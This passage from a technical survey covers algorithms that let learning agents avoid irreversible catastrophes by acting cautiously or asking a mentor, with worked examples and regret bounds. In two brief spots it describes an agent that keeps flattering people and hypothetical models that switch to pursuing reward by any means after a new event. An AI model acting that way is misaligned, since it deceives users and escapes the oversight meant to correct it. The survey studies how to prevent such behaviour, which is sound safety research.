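3. If it falls inside, commit unless earlier results from the same cube show that the average reward there is negative, after allowing for noise and for differences within the cube.

With one feature and a million rounds, the region extends 13.8 units in each direction, and each "cube" is an interval of length 0.01. If L = 1, committing inside the region has an expected loss of at most about 13.8. The algorithm detects large losses quickly. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, it may need about 460 attempts before it stops committing in an interval where the average loss is 1, but only about three where the average loss is 13.

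The expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the noise. The first term covers mistakes inside the region, and the second covers missed opportunities outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, both grow more slowly than T.

The second term can still be substantial. In a run of a million rounds with inputs from the Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values, about 4.6% of inputs lie outside the region. The learner therefore gives up at most 46,000 units of reward by abstaining there.

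The first term is a bigger problem. A learner that always abstains has a regret of at most T, so the bound is no improvement on that until the first term falls below T. If L + σ² is 1 and other constants are ignored, this takes about 24 million rounds with one feature, 10²⁰ with two and 10⁹⁹ with five. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the bound is most useful when there are few features. They suggest sharing information between neighbouring cubes, which the algorithm currently treats separately.

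The algorithm did much better in simulations than these figures suggest. With a single feature and up to 500,000 rounds, it performed well on both normally distributed and Cauchy inputs. A standard algorithm without caution did well when extreme inputs were rare, but failed badly on Cauchy inputs when the reward fell steadily with distance.

This caution is still weaker than SafeOpt's. SafeOpt tries an option only after showing that it is safe, whereas Liaw and Plaut's algorithm commits throughout the trusted region until it has evidence of harm. If the familiar input has a reward of 1 and L = 1, only inputs within distance 1 are certain not to cause an expected loss. The algorithm will still commit at distance 13, where the expected loss could be 12.

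That makes sense if a catastrophe is a loss comparable to T, because a loss of 12 is small next to a million rounds of good performance, but not if the loss of 12 is a death. Liaw and Plaut note that their model contains no unconditionally irreparable errors, since any given loss becomes tolerable in a long enough run, and they suggest traps as an alternative model. Their algorithm also requires L and the noise level in advance.

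### When doing nothing is dangerous

Liaw and Plaut's model assumes that abstaining is harmless for every input. This is realistic for a trading program that can stay out of the market. It is less realistic for a car at motorway speed, which keeps moving if it does nothing and may be hit from behind if it brakes suddenly. *Safety by Design* similarly treats an action of zero as always safe because its cost is zero, but a dose of zero can kill a patient who needs insulin.

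Sridharan and Yoo's method allows a different safe action for each input, such as braking on an empty road and staying in lane in heavy traffic. But the method needs a known safe action for every input the learner could meet, including unfamiliar ones. It also assumes that a safe action always exists, whatever the learner did before, which rules out traps.

In driving, earlier decisions can remove the safe option. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, and 102 metres from 35. If an obstacle is 80 metres away, braking will stop the car in time at the lower speed but not at the higher one. So before speeding up, the car has to check that its fallback will still work at the new speed. Sui and colleagues describe earlier work that restricts a learner to policies from which it can very probably recover, but such policies don't always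 exist.

The fallback may also carry some risk. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident in each round, a learner that uses it for a million rounds has only a 37% chance of surviving. If a short search with a 5% chance of death would lead to a policy with a tenth of the fallback's risk, the chance of survival would rise to about 86%. Refusing to explore can therefore be more dangerous than exploring, although the learner would need good evidence about both risks to know this.

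## Bayesian learners that ask a mentor when their models disagree

A learner doesn't have to know a safe action for every input in advance if it can recognize when it needs help and ask a mentor. One way to recognize this is to keep a list of theories about the environment, the mentor or both, weighted by Bayes' rule. The learner takes an action if all the plausible theories agree that it is acceptable, and lets the mentor decide if they disagree. Bengio and colleagues use a similar list to filter another policy's actions, but their filter can only reject actions.

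### Three theories about a frozen lake

Suppose an unmanned supply truck can drive around a frozen lake, for a reward of 0.5, or across it. It has three theories:

| Theory | Weight | Reward for crossing | Chance that the mentor would cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, clear ice | 60% | 0.9 | 80% |
| Firm ice under snow | 30% | 0.6 | 40% |
| Thin ice | 10% | 0 forever, because the truck sinks | 0% |

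Crossing gives an average reward of 0.72 over the theories on the first trip. A learner that considers only that trip would cross, with a 10% chance of losing the truck.

If the truck asks the mentor instead, the mentor's choice is evidence about the ice. Thin ice is ruled out immediately if the mentor crosses, and its probability rises from 10% to 25% if the mentor takes the road.

The truck can also listen to the ice. Suppose thin ice cracks audibly on half of all days and firm ice on one day in ten, and the truck has a few days to listen before its first trip. The table shows what happens if every day is quiet and the truck ignores any theory whose weight is below a threshold:

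| Quiet days | Weight of thin ice | Threshold 5% | Threshold 0.5% | Chance of so many quiet days on thin ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | ask | ask | 1 |
| 1 | 5.8% | ask | ask | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3.3% | cross | ask | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0.58% | cross | ask | 1/32 |
| 6 | 0.33% | cross | cross | 1/64 |

With the higher threshold, a truck facing thin ice has a 25% chance of being ready to cross after two days.

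### Delegative reinforcement learning

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) turns this rule into an algorithm with a regret bound. The environment has finitely many states and actions, and each of N theories describes both the environment and the mentor. Under every theory, the mentor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state must have a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

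The algorithm divides time into intervals and works like this:

1. At the start of an interval, pick a theory at random according to the weights, and plan to follow the policy that is best if it is true.
2. Before each action, check that every remaining theory gives the mentor some chance of taking it. If so, take it. Otherwise, let the mentor act.
3. Update the weights, and permanently discard every theory whose weight is below a threshold η.

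The learner can treat an action as safe if it is confident that the mentor might take it, since by assumption the mentor takes only safe actions. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task. If no action is fatal, even a mentor who acts at random qualifies, so a learner that always asked the mentor could do badly. Kosoy's learner approaches the optimal reward because it chooses the best of the actions the mentor might take.

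The chance of ever discarding the true theory, averaged over the learner's prior, is at most η(N − 1), so a smaller η gives a stronger guarantee. But with a smaller η, each request for help may yield less information, and the expected number of requests can be as high as order ln N/(ηε). With three theories and ε = 0.2, setting η to 5% allows up to a 10% chance of discarding the true theory and about 110 requests, ignoring constants, while setting it to 0.5% allows up to a 1% chance and about 1,100 requests.

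The right balance depends on how far ahead the learner plans. Kosoy weights a reward n rounds away by γⁿ, so the planning horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) rounds, or 1,000 rounds for γ = 0.999. Over a longer horizon, a few hundred requests reduce the total reward by a smaller fraction, while a trap still wipes out nearly all of it, so the learner should be more cautious. In Kosoy's result, η and the regret as a share of the maximum reward both shrink in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of requests grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4).

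If the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the threshold and the chance of discarding the truth both fall to a tenth, and the learner asks the mentor ten times as often. Protection against catastrophe requires the chance of discarding the truth to go to zero as the horizon grows, and it does, but very slowly. The designer also has to fix the horizon in advance, since η depends on it.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

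*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of theories, and it allows environments in which the same situation never recurs. The agent selects theories from most to least probable until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the selected theories.

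With β = 0.99, the truck keeps all three theories at first. In the worst case, crossing is worth 0 and the road is worth 0.5, so it takes the road. After five uneventful days, the first two theories hold 99.4% of the weight, which is more than β, so the truck drops the thin-ice theory. Crossing is now worth at least 0.6, so the truck crosses.

An agent like this would rarely try anything new on its own, so it asks the mentor when the mentor might do better. In each round it draws a theory of the environment and a theory of the mentor at random and computes how much the mentor would earn. It asks if that amount exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every available policy has a worst-case value of zero. If the truck gives its three models of the mentor the same weights as the theories above, and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, it asks in about 8% of rounds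 at first.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. An event here is any condition on the history and the next action that a program can check within set limits on time and memory. Let w_E be the prior weight of a world that behaves exactly like the real one until event E happens, and then gives zero reward forever. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w_E

the following holds for the agent's whole life: if E has never happened, the agent will not be the one to make it happen. Either the mentor causes it first or it never happens.

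The proof uses the fact that the real world and its punishing twin make identical predictions until E happens. No observation before then can lower the twin's weight relative to the real world's, so if β is high enough, the twin very probably stays in the set. Any policy that would cause E immediately then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either chooses another policy or asks the mentor.

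Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even recognize it when it happens. The same β also protects against every event whose twin has at least as much prior weight, without the risks adding up. But β may have to be extremely close to 1. If the real world has a prior weight of 1/1,000 and the twin has a millionth of that, a 1% failure rate requires 1 − β to be 10⁻¹¹. The theorem also doesn't cover a second occurrence of E, so the protection ends if the mentor causes E once, even by accident.

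Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of asking goes to zero. They give no rates for either. Like asymptotic optimality, the result about value does not rule out traps on its own, because an agent in a trap would still satisfy it.

The agent can improve on the mentor's policy instead of copying it. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, however high β is.

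### Imitating the mentor

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops rewards. The learner only tries to act as the mentor would, so it needs models of the mentor but not of the environment. Earlier theory on imitation assumed that the environment restarts, which lets a learner start over after a serious mistake, but this learner has to work without restarts.

The learner keeps a set of plausible mentor models, chosen by the same rule as Bengio and colleagues' filter, where a smaller α keeps more models. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to that action. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the learner asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

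While the truck still considers the thin-ice model plausible, the lowest probability of crossing among its models is 0 and the lowest probability of taking the road is 20%, so it takes the road in 20% of rounds and asks the mentor in the other 80%. Once it sees the mentor cross, it drops the thin-ice model and then crosses by itself in 40% of rounds, takes the road in 20% and asks in 40%.

Let w be the prior weight of the true mentor model. As with the filter, the true model very probably never leaves the set if α is small enough (here the probability is at least 1 − α/w). The bound on requests is

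expected sum of (probability of asking)³ over all rounds ≤ S, where S = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12)/α³

The expected number of requests in T rounds is therefore at most S^(1/3) T^(2/3), which is sublinear in T. In the truck example, if the first theory is true, so that w = 0.6, and α = 0.006, then S is about 480 million. Until T exceeds S, the bound is no better than assuming a request in every round.

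Another theorem limits how much likelier a bad event becomes when the learner replaces the mentor. Suppose the mentor would cause the event within t rounds with probability p. The probability that the learner's run includes the event, while the true model stays in the set throughout, is at most

t²S / (ln M − 3 ln ln(1 + M^(1/3)))³, where M = t²S/(27p)

This bound goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. In the truck example, p would have to be well below 10^(−100,000) to bring the bound to 1% over 1,000 rounds. In practice, the theorem protects against things the mentor would *never* do, but hardly protects against one-in-a-billion accidents.

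The risk can increase because the learner sometimes acts and sometimes asks. If the mentor takes the road 20% of the time, the truck takes it by itself in 20% of rounds and asks in the other 80%. The mentor takes the road in a fifth of the rounds where the truck asks, which brings the total to 36%. An action's probability can at most double in each round, but the increases can multiply over many rounds.

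The method does far better in a simulation than these bounds suggest. The learner stood in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, and it had 531,441 candidate models of the agent's choices. A client would quit if they noticed that the recommendations no longer followed their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked the mentor for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. For this problem, the bound S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

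*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) explains why the learner should use the lowest probability that any plausible model gives an action, not the average. Developers often train a language model for reward while limiting how far it may drift from a model that imitates people. But for every model of a person, there is another that behaves identically until some new event and then pursues the reward by any means. If describing this switch takes 20 extra bits, the second model has about a millionth as much weight as the first, and data from before the event can't reduce that ratio. An average over models therefore gives the reckless behaviour some probability, and a strong optimizer can exploit it within a small drift limit. The lowest probability is zero if any plausible model rules the behaviour out.

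### Making the agent afraid of losing what it has

The most recent algorithm in this line, from *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), is simpler. It is an ordinary Bayesian agent that maximizes expected reward, but its prior allows rewards as low as −L, even though actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has, by its own estimate, little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new.

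Suppose the truck counts sinking as a permanent reward of −100. Crossing the ice then looks better than taking the road only when the probability assigned to thin ice is below about 0.3%, which takes seven quiet days to reach. If even the best policy has an expected value of −1 or less, the agent hands the next step to a mentor.

It also hands control to a mentor at random, with probability t^(−1/3) in round t, and these handovers last longer as the run goes on. This takes a lot of the mentor's time early on. With γ = 0.9, a mentor is in charge nearly a fifth of the time around round one million, and about 3% of the time around round one billion.

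In return, the agent can learn from several mentors, and its performance guarantee includes a rate, unlike Cohen and Hutter's. For any small ε, the number of rounds, out of the first T, in which it does worse than the best mentor by more than ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). This comparison excludes mentors it almost never consults. The safety guarantee is similar to the 2020 one in that the agent's own policy won't trigger a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has, but the new bound doesn't get worse as the environment becomes more complex.

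### If the true theory is missing

These guarantees all assume realizability, meaning that one of the learner's models is correct. Otherwise the models can all make the same error, and the learner won't ask the mentor because they don't disagree. For example, if the truck has no theory that the ice is thin, its other two theories agree that crossing is safe, and it crosses without asking.

Experience may not correct such an error. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) studies an agent that can either be honest or flatter people. Suppose honesty succeeds 90% of the time and flattery 60%, but the agent wrongly assumes that the two rates add up to 100%. If it starts with flattery, it concludes that honesty would succeed only 40% of the time, so it keeps flattering people and never discovers its mistake. Making honesty more rewarding than flattery is not enough to prevent this.

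Cohen and Hutter reply that the list can be made very large. It could include every random process that a computer program can approximate, which they consider broad enough to make the assumption innocuous. This is reasonable in theory, but the true model may then have a tiny weight. In the paper on imitation, Cohen and colleagues are more cautious. They concede that in many realistic settings no model on the list will match the mentor exactly, and they hope that a close match would be enough.

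Both papers suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while, so that the true theory gains weight before the learner takes over. If each observation refutes theories that hold half of the weight, the true theory's weight doubles every round and can rise from one in a million to about a half in 19 rounds. But if each rival differs from the true theory in only one round, and no two rivals differ from it in the same round, the true theory gains weight very slowly.

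### The cost of computing the weights

Even if the list contains the truth, the learner has to compute the weights. Plaut and colleagues object that Kosoy's method needs a Bayesian posterior, which is intractable without strong assumptions such as a finite list of theories. Updating a million theories each round is feasible, but an environment with 100 unknown yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ possible versions. The travel agency's half a million models were easy to handle because the program could update each of the twelve independent unknown features separately.

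A long list of theories also weakens Kosoy's regret bound. In the worst case, and ignoring constants, the bound guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds N⁶ rounds, where N is the number of theories. That is 729 rounds for three theories, a million for ten and 10¹⁸ for a thousand. The bound depends explicitly on the number of theories. The number of states doesn't appear in Kosoy's theorem, although Plaut and colleagues say that the bound grows linearly with it.

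Kosoy describes the restriction to finite lists as a current limitation of the analysis. Cohen and Hutter accept an intractable agent in exchange for their guarantee, and they expect better shortcuts for Bayesian reasoning to help their agent too. Cohen's 2024 paper recommends replacing ordinary imitation with the cautious imitator, but says that the tools to test this proposal don't exist yet. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent relies on a prior that no computer can calculate exactly, and they leave approximations to future work.

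*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes training a neural network to approximate the posterior by rewarding it for covering all the plausible explanations of the data instead of settling on one. A system built on it could then reject an action even if it is dangerous under only some plausible readings of its instructions. This is probably the most practical answer to the objection so far, but the theorems don't carry over automatically. If the network misses a theory, such as the one with the thin ice in the truck example, the effect is the same as leaving that theory off the list.

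### Mentors who make mistakes or don't answer

A mentor has an easier task than an overseer who watches the learner and intervenes. The mentor only has to know one safe thing to do, while the overseer has to recognize every dangerous plan, including ones no person would think of.

But the learners trust the mentor completely on this point. In Kosoy's algorithm, an action passes the check if the mentor has any chance of taking it. If a surgeon makes a certain fatal slip once in 10,000 operations, a learner that knows this would treat the slip as safe and might choose it deliberately if its current theory recommends it. For Cohen and Hutter's agent and for Ebtekar and Cohen's, a mistake by the mentor sets a precedent. The imitator is the least exposed because, as long as the true model stays in its set, it never makes the slip on its own more often than the surgeon would.

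All four algorithms also assume that the mentor acts in the same round in which the learner asks, and none has a rule for when the mentor is unavailable. The truck can wait at the edge of the lake, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres if the mentor takes two seconds to respond. The car would have to predict that its theories are about to disagree and ask the mentor beforehand.

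## Learners that ask a mentor in unfamiliar situations

Bayesian learners ask for help when their theories conflict. Plaut and colleagues use a simpler signal, where the learner asks the mentor for help if the current situation is too different from those in which it has already seen the mentor act. The learner needs a set of candidate policies for the mentor and a way to measure how similar two situations are, but it doesn't need a model of the environment. As the run gets longer, both the total risk the learner adds and the share of rounds in which it asks for help go to zero.

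### Local generalization

Suppose an AI system reads X-rays and decides whether to order a biopsy or wait, with a doctor as its mentor. It has seen the doctor order a biopsy for a 3 mm spot, and the next patient has a 3.1 mm spot. If the spots are otherwise alike, a biopsy is probably about as safe for this patient as whatever the doctor would choose.

Local generalization makes this precise. Let μₜ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in round t after action a in situation s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action in s. Then there is a constant L such that, for all situations s and s′,

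|μₜ(s, m(s)) − μₜ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

The first term on the left is a patient's safety under the doctor's choice for them, and the second is the same patient's safety under the doctor's choice for someone similar. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, copying the decision from the 3 mm spot lowers the safety of the patient with the 3.1 mm spot by at most one percentage point.

The mentor can therefore switch actions only where the choice hardly matters. If the doctor waits below 3 mm and orders a biopsy above that, the two choices must be about equally safe at 3 mm. At 5 mm, waiting can be at most 20 percentage points more dangerous than ordering a biopsy.

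If the danger jumped at exactly 3 mm, spots of 2.99 and 3.01 mm would violate the assumption under an encoding that records only size. Plaut and colleagues reply that such spots are not really similar, and that a more nuanced encoding would reflect this. It might, for example, include a feature for which side of the threshold a spot is on. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends heavily on the encoding. Two camera images of a junction may differ only in the few pixels that show a red or green light, and an encoding for driving has to place them far apart.

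The learner needs only the distance from the present input to the nearest of certain earlier ones, and doesn't have to know L or see the encoding. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, although a perfect mentor makes the assumption easier to justify. If the doctor always takes the safest action and the risk of each action changes by at most L per unit of distance, local generalization holds with the constant 2L. The factor of 2 arises because the argument applies the bound on risk twice, once in going from one patient to the other, where the doctor's action is the safest, and once in going back.

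Local generalization alone is not enough (Theorem 4.1), so the positive results also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn.

### When the learner asks

The algorithm runs an ordinary online learner, such as a version of Hedge, and puts a check in front of it. It uses a distance ε and an expected number k of random queries, both set according to the horizon T. In each round, it does the following:

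1. The ordinary learner proposes an action for the present input.
2. The algorithm looks for the nearest stored input at which the mentor took this same action. If the distance is more than ε, or no such input exists, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the input with that action.
3. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.
4. With probability k/T, whatever happened in the earlier steps, it trains the ordinary learner on the mentor's answer for this round, and asks for that answer if it doesn't have it yet.

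Suppose ε is 0.1 mm and the algorithm has stored two cases, a 2 mm spot where the doctor waited and a 4 mm spot where the doctor ordered a biopsy. If the ordinary learner proposes a biopsy for a 4.05 mm spot, the algorithm accepts. If the learner proposes waiting instead, the algorithm asks the doctor, because the nearest case of waiting is 2.05 mm away. For a 3 mm spot, it asks the doctor whichever action the learner proposes.

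The ordinary learner trains only on the random queries, because unfamiliar cases are not a fair sample of all cases and the proof relies on training rounds being chosen purely at random.

### Few mistakes, each of them cheap

The two parts of the algorithm limit different things. The ordinary learner limits how often the proposal differs from the mentor's action. The check limits the cost of each such mistake, because it lets a proposal through only if the mentor took the same action within distance ε. By local generalization, the action is then at most Lε less safe than the mentor's. So

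added risk ≤ (number of mistakes) × Lε

where the added risk is the sum over all rounds of the safety lost compared with the mentor's action. The learner's overall chance of survival is lower than the mentor's by at most this sum.

In an example with a million rounds, two actions, L = 1 and inputs between 0 and 1, one of 100 candidate policies always agrees with the mentor. A good learner that saw an answer in every round would make at most six mistakes. The 2025 paper sets ε to 0.001 and k to about 31,600, so the ordinary learner sees an answer in about one round out of 32. It may therefore make about 32 mistakes for each of those six, or about 190 in total. Each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so together they add at most 19%.

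Both the check and a good learner are necessary. Each of the 190 mistakes could be fatal without the check, and the check alone could still allow a loss of 0.001 in every round, which would add up to 1,000 over a million rounds.

The check causes few queries. If it prompts a query and the proposed action is right, the algorithm stores the input, and the check won't prompt another query for the same action within 0.001 of that input. At most 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1 can be that far apart, so the two actions allow at most 2,000 such queries. If the proposed action is wrong, the query counts among the 190 mistakes. The total is at most about 33,800 queries, nearly all of them random.

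The next table repeats the calculation for other horizons:

| Rounds (T) | Mistakes | Cost of each | Added risk | Share of rounds with a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 60 | 0.01 | 60% | 12.6% |
| 10⁶ | 190 | 0.001 | 19% | 3.4% |
| 10⁸ | 600 | 0.0001 | 6% | 1.0% |
| 10¹² | 6,000 | 0.000001 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The number of mistakes grows, but the loss from each one falls faster, so the total loss shrinks (subconstant regret). The published settings can also be improved in this example. With ε = 0.0001 and a million rounds, the added risk falls from 19% to 1.9%, while the share of queries rises only to 5.2%.

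The limit on the loss from a single action holds in every round, however badly the ordinary learner performs. Once ε is below 1/L, the algorithm can never take an action that is certain to be fatal when the mentor's action is certain to be safe. But the learner isn't given L, so it can't check whether ε is small enough yet.

### The subconstant regret theorems

The main theorem of the 2024 paper requires local generalization and one of two further conditions. Either the mentor's policy class has finite VC dimension and the adversary is smooth, or the class has finite Littlestone dimension and the adversary is unrestricted. These are the standard conditions for ordinary online learning. In their conference slides, Plaut and colleagues sum up the result by saying that a class learnable without catastrophic risk is also learnable when that risk is present, given a mentor and the ability to transfer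 knowledge between similar inputs.

Let n be the number of dimensions of the input, d the VC or Littlestone dimension, and D the largest distance between two inputs in the run. For two actions, the theorem gives

- expected regret of order (dL/σ) T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T
- expected queries of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ)

For an unrestricted adversary, the bounds do not depend on σ. As in Theorem 4.1, regret is the gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the learner's. With more than two actions, one copy of the algorithm runs for each action and predicts whether the mentor would take it. The learner acts without asking the mentor if no copy signals a query and at least one predicts yes. Both bounds then grow in proportion to the number of actions.

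Up to logarithms, the 2025 paper obtains regret of order T^(−1/(2n+2)) with a number of queries of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). In one dimension, its algorithm makes fewer queries than the earlier one (order T^(3/4) rather than T^(5/6)) but has somewhat larger regret (order T^(−1/4) rather than T^(−1/3)).

Some problems are easier in this setting than in ordinary online learning. An unrestricted adversary can defeat an ordinary learner of cutoff rules by choosing inputs ever closer to the cutoff. Under local generalization, this attack does little harm because the two actions are almost equally safe near the cutoff.

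Plaut and colleagues use this in a second algorithm for inputs on a line. It divides the line into buckets of width 1/g, asks once in each bucket it encounters and repeats that answer for later inputs in the same bucket. After T/g rounds in one bucket, it splits the bucket in half and asks again if an input falls in the half without an answer. If the mentor's policy divides the line into at most K segments with one action each, then for any sequence of inputs

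queries ≤ (D + 4)g and regret ≤ 2LKT/g²

For a cutoff rule, which has two segments, the learner asks in at most 16% of rounds and adds a risk of at most 0.4% when there are a million rounds, g = 31,623 and L = D = 1. The 2024 paper leaves open whether every class with finite VC dimension can be learned safely against an unrestricted adversary.

### From survival to high reward

A robot that never leaves its charging station may stay safe but achieve nothing. The 2024 paper ends with the open question of whether a learner can also earn a high reward in a Markov decision process where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the learner. Formally, both its regret and its number of queries should be sublinear. The 2025 paper shows that this is possible under assumptions like those above. An earlier version, *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*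 (2025), already stated the surprising result that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in this setting also earns a high reward.

The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns any solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

1. **From full feedback to feedback on request.** A learner designed to see the mentor's answer in every round sees it only in a random share k/T of rounds. Its number of mistakes grows by a factor of at most T/k.
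2. **From feedback on request to avoiding catastrophe.** The check for unfamiliar inputs limits the cost of each mistake to Lε.
3. **From avoiding catastrophe to high reward.** This step doesn't change the algorithm at all.

The first two steps work for many ordinary learners, while the 2024 proof covers only one version of Hedge. But the ordinary learner must make few mistakes. If its regret grew like the square root of the number of answers it saw, it could make √T mistakes even with an answer in every round. The bound on added risk would then go to zero only if ε shrank faster than 1/√T, and in two or more dimensions the bound on queries would exceed T. The proof therefore relies on realizability, under which the number of mistakes grows much more slowly.

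The third step also requires local generalization to hold for state transitions. In any state, taking the mentor's action for that state must lead to nearly the same distribution of next states as taking the mentor's action for a similar state. The probability of any set of next states can differ by at most L times the distance between the two states. Regret is then the difference between the total rewards of the mentor and the learner when both start from the same state and each follows its own sequence of states.

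Plaut and colleagues split this difference into two parts. The first is due to actions, since the learner may act worse than the mentor would in the same state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this part is at most the number of mistakes. The second is due to states, since the learner may end up in states where even the mentor would earn little. For a learner in Hell, this second part accounts for almost all of the loss.

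To bound the second part, we compare the probabilities that a robot and its mentor are in any given set of rooms in a large building. Both start in the same place. In each later round, their probabilities can come to differ more only because the robot's action leads somewhere other than where the mentor's action would have led from the same room. Suppose that in round 5 the two actions differ most in their chance of reaching the east wing, and the mentor's action is more likely to reach it. If we define "catastrophe" in round 5 as failing to reach the east wing, the difference between those chances is exactly the added risk of a catastrophe in that round.

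This definition is legitimate because the guarantee covers every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. The learner never observes risks or rewards, so it behaves in the same way whichever definition applies, and a single run satisfies the bound for all of them at once. The proof chooses the worst set of rooms separately for each round. If R is the bound on the added risk, all the differences together add up to at most R. At any time, the learner's chance of being in any set of states is therefore within R of the mentor's, and

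regret ≤ (number of mistakes) + T × R

So safety from one danger would not be enough. The robot that stays at its charging station avoids falling down the stairs, but it fails badly if catastrophe is defined as not reaching the east wing. To be safe under every definition of catastrophe, a learner has to go more or less where the mentor goes.

The formula also shows why R must be subconstant. If R stayed at 1%, regret could be 1% of T forever. For the settings in the example with 100 policies, the regret bound is about 19% of the maximum reward for a million rounds and 0.6% for a trillion. In general, regret is of order

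L T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) (d log T + 1/σ)

and the number of queries grows with the same power of T.

Plaut and colleagues know of only two earlier papers that use outside help to guarantee high reward despite irreversible actions, and Kosoy's is one of them. Both assume a finite number of states, so a learner with enough time could ask for help in every one, while the new result allows infinitely many states.

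The smoothness condition is more restrictive here than it looks because the environment is now the adversary. If every action leads to exactly one next state, the distribution of that state is as concentrated as possible. In a deterministic world with infinitely many states, the theorem usually applies only if the policy class has finite Littlestone dimension, which excludes even simple cutoff rules.

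### The cost of many dimensions

The examples so far had a single measurement per input. With n measurements, the share of rounds in which the learner asks falls like T^(−1/(2n+2)). With constants ignored, that gives:

| Dimensions (n) | Share of queries at a million rounds | Rounds until the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

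With ten dimensions, the rate is T^(−1/22), so at a billion rounds per second the learner would need about 3 × 10²⁷ years to reach 1%. The 2024 algorithm has an even slower rate of T^(−1/42), which gives 72% after a million rounds and 1% after 10⁸⁴ rounds.

The reason is the number of stored cases needed to make everything familiar. Having one within about 0.1 of every point takes on the order of ten cases on a line and ten billion in ten dimensions. The algorithm therefore has to use a coarse ε, about 0.29 for ten dimensions and a million rounds, so a single mistake may add up to 0.29L to the risk. With the 100 policies from before and L = 1, the bound on added risk is 3.2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

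The constants weaken the published bound on queries further. For two actions and inputs at most distance 1 apart, it stays above T in ten dimensions until about 10³⁷ rounds. For any choice of ε and k that brings the bound on added risk to zero, the bound on the share of queries falls more slowly than T^(−1/(n+1)), so in ten dimensions it would still take more than 10²² rounds to reach 1%.

Plaut and colleagues point out that earlier work on infinite state spaces without traps has a regret bound with the same exponent, so catastrophes don't cause this difficulty. The difficulty depends partly on the space that the observed inputs actually fill. If ten measurements always rise and fall together along one line, a learner can cover them about as easily as a single measurement. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with a set of recorded cases, so that the learner doesn't have to cover the whole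 space with its own questions.

### What the method needs

The candidate policies can be black boxes, because the learner only needs to know what each one proposes for an input. A policy loses weight when its proposal differs from the mentor's answer, so the learner doesn't have to carry out the proposals to learn from them. In this respect the method is much safer than Exp3, which has to try actions to learn about them.

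The algorithm approximates an infinite policy class with a finite list of policies, which can be very long. With a million rounds, the list has up to 41 million policies if the class has VC dimension 1, and up to about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ if it has VC dimension 2. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because producing this list takes so much computation.

The learner also has to know a policy class that contains the mentor's policy. This requirement is hard to meet when the class is a handful of trained neural networks and the mentor is a human. If the best network disagreed with the mentor in 0.1% of a million rounds, the learner could make at least 1,000 further mistakes. At 0.001 per mistake, these would raise the bound on added risk by 1, making the bound useless. The check would still limit the risk added by each action.

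In practice, the check would rely on a detector of unfamiliar inputs, and Plaut and colleagues call reliable detection a major open problem. Some errors would do little harm. For example, always reporting half the true distance would have the same effect as doubling L, which the learner doesn't need to know. It is much more dangerous if the detector occasionally reports a completely new situation as familiar, because the harm from a mistake there has no useful limit.

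Even a perfect detector can compare only what the learner observes. Two patients may have identical X-rays when only one is allergic to the anaesthetic. The theorems assume that the input contains everything relevant.

The mentor has to be safe, because the learner is guaranteed only to be nearly as safe as the mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe during the run and the learner adds 2%, the total risk is up to 7%. Unlike Kosoy's learner, this one has no guarantee of outperforming a mediocre mentor. The mentor must also follow one fixed policy throughout and answer within the round. Liaw and Plaut add that giving every AI system its own human supervisor may become impractical as the number of systems grows. If each system asked for help in 3.4% of rounds, as in the one-dimensional example, 1,000 systems would keep 34 mentors busy on average, and more at the beginning,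 when most situations are new.

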